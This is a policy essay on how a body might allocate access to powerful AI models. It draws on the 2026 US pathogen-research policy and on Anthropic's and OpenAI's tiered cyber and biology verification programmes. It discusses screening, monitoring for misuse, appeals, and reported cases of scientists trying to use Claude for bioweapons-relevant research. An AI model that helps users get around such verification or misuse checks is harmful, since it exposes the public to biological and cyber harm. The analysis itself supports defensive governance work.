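*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the earlier American system as built around a limited list of regulated pathogens. The policy that replaced it in July 2026 is based on what the research might lead to. The U.S. government will not fund work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it to spread or resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. A project that only has the potential to do this can go ahead if an independent review body finds that it falls outside the ban.

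1. The principal investigator declares in writing whether the project meets either definition.
2. If it might, the investigator and a committee of at least five people at the same institution write the first analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they write the full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.
4. A single national review body, which includes specialists in medicine, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement, makes a recommendation. It should take no more than 90 days, or 30 in an emergency.
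5. The institution checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan. A researcher whose work strays into the banned category has to stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

The first step relies on honesty, so the review body can audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project carries no such risk. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

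An AI body could copy the audits cheaply. If each declaration had a one-in-four chance of being audited, an organisation that made a false declaration in four successive rounds would have a 68 per cent chance of facing at least one audit. The threat of a five-year ban should deter a university that expects to apply again, but it would do little to deter somebody who needs the model only once.

Scientists have objected mainly to the wording. The Society of Environmental Journalists' summary *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter rules fear more confusion about what the government will fund. One of these supporters, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins,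 expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology has warned that the limits could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*.

Earlier projects give these fears some support. In 2025, agencies paused 40 projects under a presidential order, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main American funder of medical research, kept flagged projects on hold until the new review process was ready. By then, some teams had waited more than a year because of an untested suspicion. Agencies had until mid-October to set up the review body, and it is not clear that they did.

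A list of banned organisms is easy to apply, but it misses dangerous ones that nobody thought to include. Defining danger by outcome covers more but leaves applicants unsure what is banned. A body allocating AI access would have the same difficulty with a term like "harmful cyber use". It could publish worked examples and let applicants ask for a ruling before they spend days on a proposal.

The policy does not ban purely computational work unless a foreign country or organisation "of concern" is involved. Otherwise, a team that used a frontier model to design a dangerous virus would come under the ban only if it also planned to make one. An allocating body therefore could not rely on American biology rules to catch such a project, and would itself have to examine requests for help with design.

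### Supercomputers, laboratories and export rules

Public computing centres must follow many conditions set by others. Lane and colleagues list export controls, the vendor's terms, the contracts under which the host bought the machine, and the laws that apply to users. These can prevent a centre from admitting a foreign team it would otherwise accept.

American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. It exempts fundamental research, which scientists intend to publish openly. An open project can therefore include foreign scientists whom the same laboratory would have to keep out of a controlled one. A body that allocates AI access could similarly apply lighter checks to most applicants who promise to publish, since a company or an army gains less from results that its rivals can read. This would not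 apply to research whose published results would themselves be dangerous.

Some facilities restrict what they can be used for. CERN's convention rules out military work, and Oak Ridge forbids its supercomputer users to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The European Union's main research programme requires most of its projects to focus on civil uses.

Rules about permitted uses, such as "civilian use only", are simple to write but hard to apply to general-purpose tools. The same airflow calculation can help design an airliner or a missile. A civilian-only rule would also admit a civilian criminal and turn away a military hospital. For security work, it works better to require that users test only systems they own or have the owner's authorisation to test. OpenAI uses this condition for its cyber programme.

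### How AI companies verify their users

In April 2026, while Anthropic was inviting a few dozen organisations into Project Glasswing, OpenAI planned to verify thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Both companies now follow this principle, with several levels of access instead of one list.

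Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels. All of them include Mythos 5.2, but the safeguards loosen as the level rises.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks to test an organisation's defences | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
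| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applicant shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For the second level, it also needs background checks on staff, company-controlled devices and proof that it does relevant work, such as a recognised accreditation. A small testing firm without accreditation can instead provide a year-old business registration, two certified testers and a recent client reference or report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the highest level. Some uses, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, are prohibited at every level.

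OpenAI's programme has a public level and two that need approval, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks. Individuals can apply only for Blue. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs additional approval. Neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access. Approved users still start each task with the normal safeguards until somebody turns on the extra abilities, to limit the harm from a careless or stolen session. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that, since September, individual members have also had to log in with a physical security key or go back to ordinary access.

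OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out a separate procedure for biology, open to organisations whose planned research fits their mission. They must name somebody to watch for threats from their own staff, and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. Anthropic likewise keeps its biology safeguards in place for people it has approved for cyber work. A body allocating access should also approve biology and cyber uses separately, because a good record in testing networks is no evidence that somebody can be trusted with pathogens.

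Helton, a security researcher, compares these programmes in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* with the checks that banks make on their customers. A bank establishes what is normal for a customer so that it can spot unusual activity, and it examines riskier customers more closely. Helton is unsure whether the programmes are meant to provide safety or protection from lawsuits.

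The evidence that companies accept favours people with a public record. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, looked at early approvals under Anthropic's programme and thought that applicants succeeded because they had published work connected to a particular organisation. Such work is reasonable evidence of honesty, but a competent engineer at a water utility in Malawi may have none. The body allocating access could accept other evidence from applicants like this, such as confirmation from the national regulator, a visit or a successful round at a lower level of access.

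### Graded access in the invented round

Graded access would save the body a lot of screening work. Suppose 90 of the 110 shortlisted applications need only the public version of the model and 20 need abilities that it blocks. A one-hour identity check for each of the 90 and a six-hour check for each of the 20 would take 210 hours, compared with 660 if all 110 got the six-hour check.

Staged access reduces the harm from false alarms. If screeners have doubts about an honest team, they can let it begin on the public version while a second examiner reviews the case. Anthropic similarly gives an applicant the lower level of access while it considers the higher one. A drug-discovery project might lose nothing in those weeks, because it has data to prepare and code to write. But a firm that tests networks would gain very little, because the public version refuses to do that work.

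For urgent needs, even a two-week check is too slow. The body could screen hospitals, utilities and health agencies between rounds and keep a register of those it has cleared. A utility with an emergency would then only have to explain its intended use. The register should be open to any organisation that meets published criteria, or it would become another secret list of trusted partners.

### Monitoring, suspension and appeal

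A check before the award can't predict everything a team will do over six months. Because the model stays on the supplier's or the body's computers, the body can also monitor how winners use it. Software compares each project's use with the approved purpose and refers anything unusual to a person for review.

False alarms are a problem here too, and a bigger one, because the software checks each project many times. Suppose it wrongly flags one in every 200 blocks of innocent use. Over 80 blocks, an honest team has a chance of 1 − 0.995⁸⁰, about 33 per cent, of setting off at least one false alarm. If every alarm stopped the project automatically, about 25 of the 75 main winners would lose access without having done anything wrong.

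The response should therefore grow with the evidence.

- Staff read the flagged use within a day and close the case if there is an obvious explanation.
- If the use is still puzzling, they ask the team about it and switch off only the ability in question.
- If they see signs of serious harm, they suspend the whole project at once and give written reasons.
- If the team cannot answer those reasons, the body ends the award and may bar the organisation from later rounds.

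A suspension sets a team back even if the body lifts it. A team that uses its 80 blocks evenly would lose the use of about six during a two-week suspension. If the team turns out to be innocent, it should get those blocks back and extra time to use them.

Developers currently offer only limited remedies. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a rejected applicant can try again after seven days. If the safeguards still block an approved user's legitimate work, the user can report it on a form, according to a letter from Anthropic (2026). OpenAI's users can contact its support staff, and OpenAI can suspend biology access without a refund. In each case, the company that made the decision also reviews it. This is normal for a business, but an international body that decides who gets a public good should let people appeal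 to somebody else.

An appeal panel could have three members, none from the screening team, with at least one technical expert. It would need a deadline of perhaps ten working days, because an appeal that lasts half a round would do little to help a team whose access runs for six months. The body could hold back one main award until the appeals are over. With a second examiner, it would wrongly refuse an honest team on the shortlist only about once in four rounds, so one reserved award would usually be enough.

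The body can't always tell an applicant why it was refused. It can say that it could not confirm who owned the company or that the company's security was inadequate, and the applicant can then correct the problem. But it may have to keep a warning from an intelligence service secret. In such cases, British immigration tribunals use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue on behalf of the person it concerns. They usually can't discuss the evidence with that person, who may be the only one able to explain it. Even so, this is better than a refusal that nobody outside the screening team has tested.

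### Keeping out rivals and whole nationalities

Screening lets a few people exclude anyone, for reasons they can often keep secret. A supplier that wants to keep out a company building a competing model can call the refusal a security measure, and so can a member state that wants to keep out another state's best laboratory.

The quickest way to screen is by nationality, as the United States did in June when it barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models. Representative Lori Trahan objected at the time to officials deciding access company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight." AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) also quotes the security expert Alex Stamos, who said almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. The new biology policy also excludes whole countries, since the government will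 not fund any research in a "country of concern."

One argument for considering an applicant's country is that a laboratory in an authoritarian state may have good intentions and still be unable to refuse its own security service. In October, a page on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed among its grounds for refusal an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

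But this is a reason to examine where the work happens and who controls it, and an applicant's nationality is poor evidence of either. When CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, it cut ties with Russian institutions but let Russian physicists employed elsewhere stay. An AI body could do the same. It could also offer an applicant in a risky country the public version of the model, or let them use restricted abilities at a partner laboratory abroad.

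Applicants may also be treated unequally without any rule that requires it. Suppose that 200 of the 990 honest applicants come from states without a frontier developer. If the check wrongly flags 15 per cent of them and 2.5 per cent of the others, it produces 30 false alarms in the first group and 20 in the second. The overall false-alarm rate is still about 5 per cent, but a fifth of the applicants receive three-fifths of the false alarms. This could easily happen if the screening team relied on company registers and news archives that cover rich countries better.

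The body should publish refusals by region as part of the audit of each stage. But with only about five false alarms on a shortlist, a pattern could take years to emerge. A faster test is to give the screening team fictitious files that are identical except for the country and see whether it treats them differently. The body could also require team members from at least two regions to agree to any refusal. This would make it harder for one government to use the team against its rivals, though two regions could still agree to exclude a third.

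### Leaked plans

The screening team would hold the most sensitive files, because it alone sees both the applicants' names and their plans. The registrar should release files to the team only for shortlisted applications, and delete those of unsuccessful applicants once the time for appeals has passed. Screening staff should not be allowed to go straight to work for a competitor of an applicant they have screened.

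Monitoring creates a second, larger store of secrets, since the logs may contain months of a team's research. If the supplier keeps them, it can read the work of people who may be its competitors, and a government with power over the supplier could demand them. Anthropic requires most users in its cyber programme to let it keep their data, though it exempts some organisations and plans to let others store the data on computers they control. A body could hold the logs itself, let software search them, and allow staff to open only the parts the software flags. Some privacy techniques would prevent even the host from seeing what a user does, which would appeal to a drug company and a weapons designer for the same reason. Lane and colleagues mention one such technique for quantum machines, blind computing, and point out that it reduces transparency and accountability.

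### Harm by approved users

Some people who pass every check will misuse the model. In the calculation above, one malicious applicant in ten gets through the first check. An honest organisation may also employ someone dishonest or have its passwords stolen, and scientists with real credentials can do dangerous work. Gounder (2026), a doctor and journalist, describes in *Anthropic report* five cases that Anthropic published in September, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder stresses that Anthropic blocked these conversations although no law required it to.

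The developers' rules reduce the damage one bad user can do. Limiting the number of approved people makes it easier to find out who was responsible for misuse. Passwords expire quickly, so a thief can't use a stolen one for long. Anthropic and OpenAI also forbid approved users to give customers access without permission, because one approved firm could otherwise serve hundreds of people nobody had checked.

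An AI body could also make it a condition that an organisation is responsible for the people it names, as the American biology policy does when it lets agencies treat a researcher's violation as the institution's. This gives a university a strong reason to supervise its staff. But too harsh a penalty would also give the university a reason to hide an incident, so reporting one promptly should count heavily in its favour.

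Withdrawing access stops further use but does not take back answers already given. For the few abilities that could cause a catastrophe in a single session, the body should not depend on catching misuse afterwards. It could restrict projects that need those abilities to supervised rooms at a few inspected sites, as is done for smallpox research, with a second approved person present. Teams from poor countries would need their travel costs paid, and some excellent teams would decide that the trouble was not worth it.
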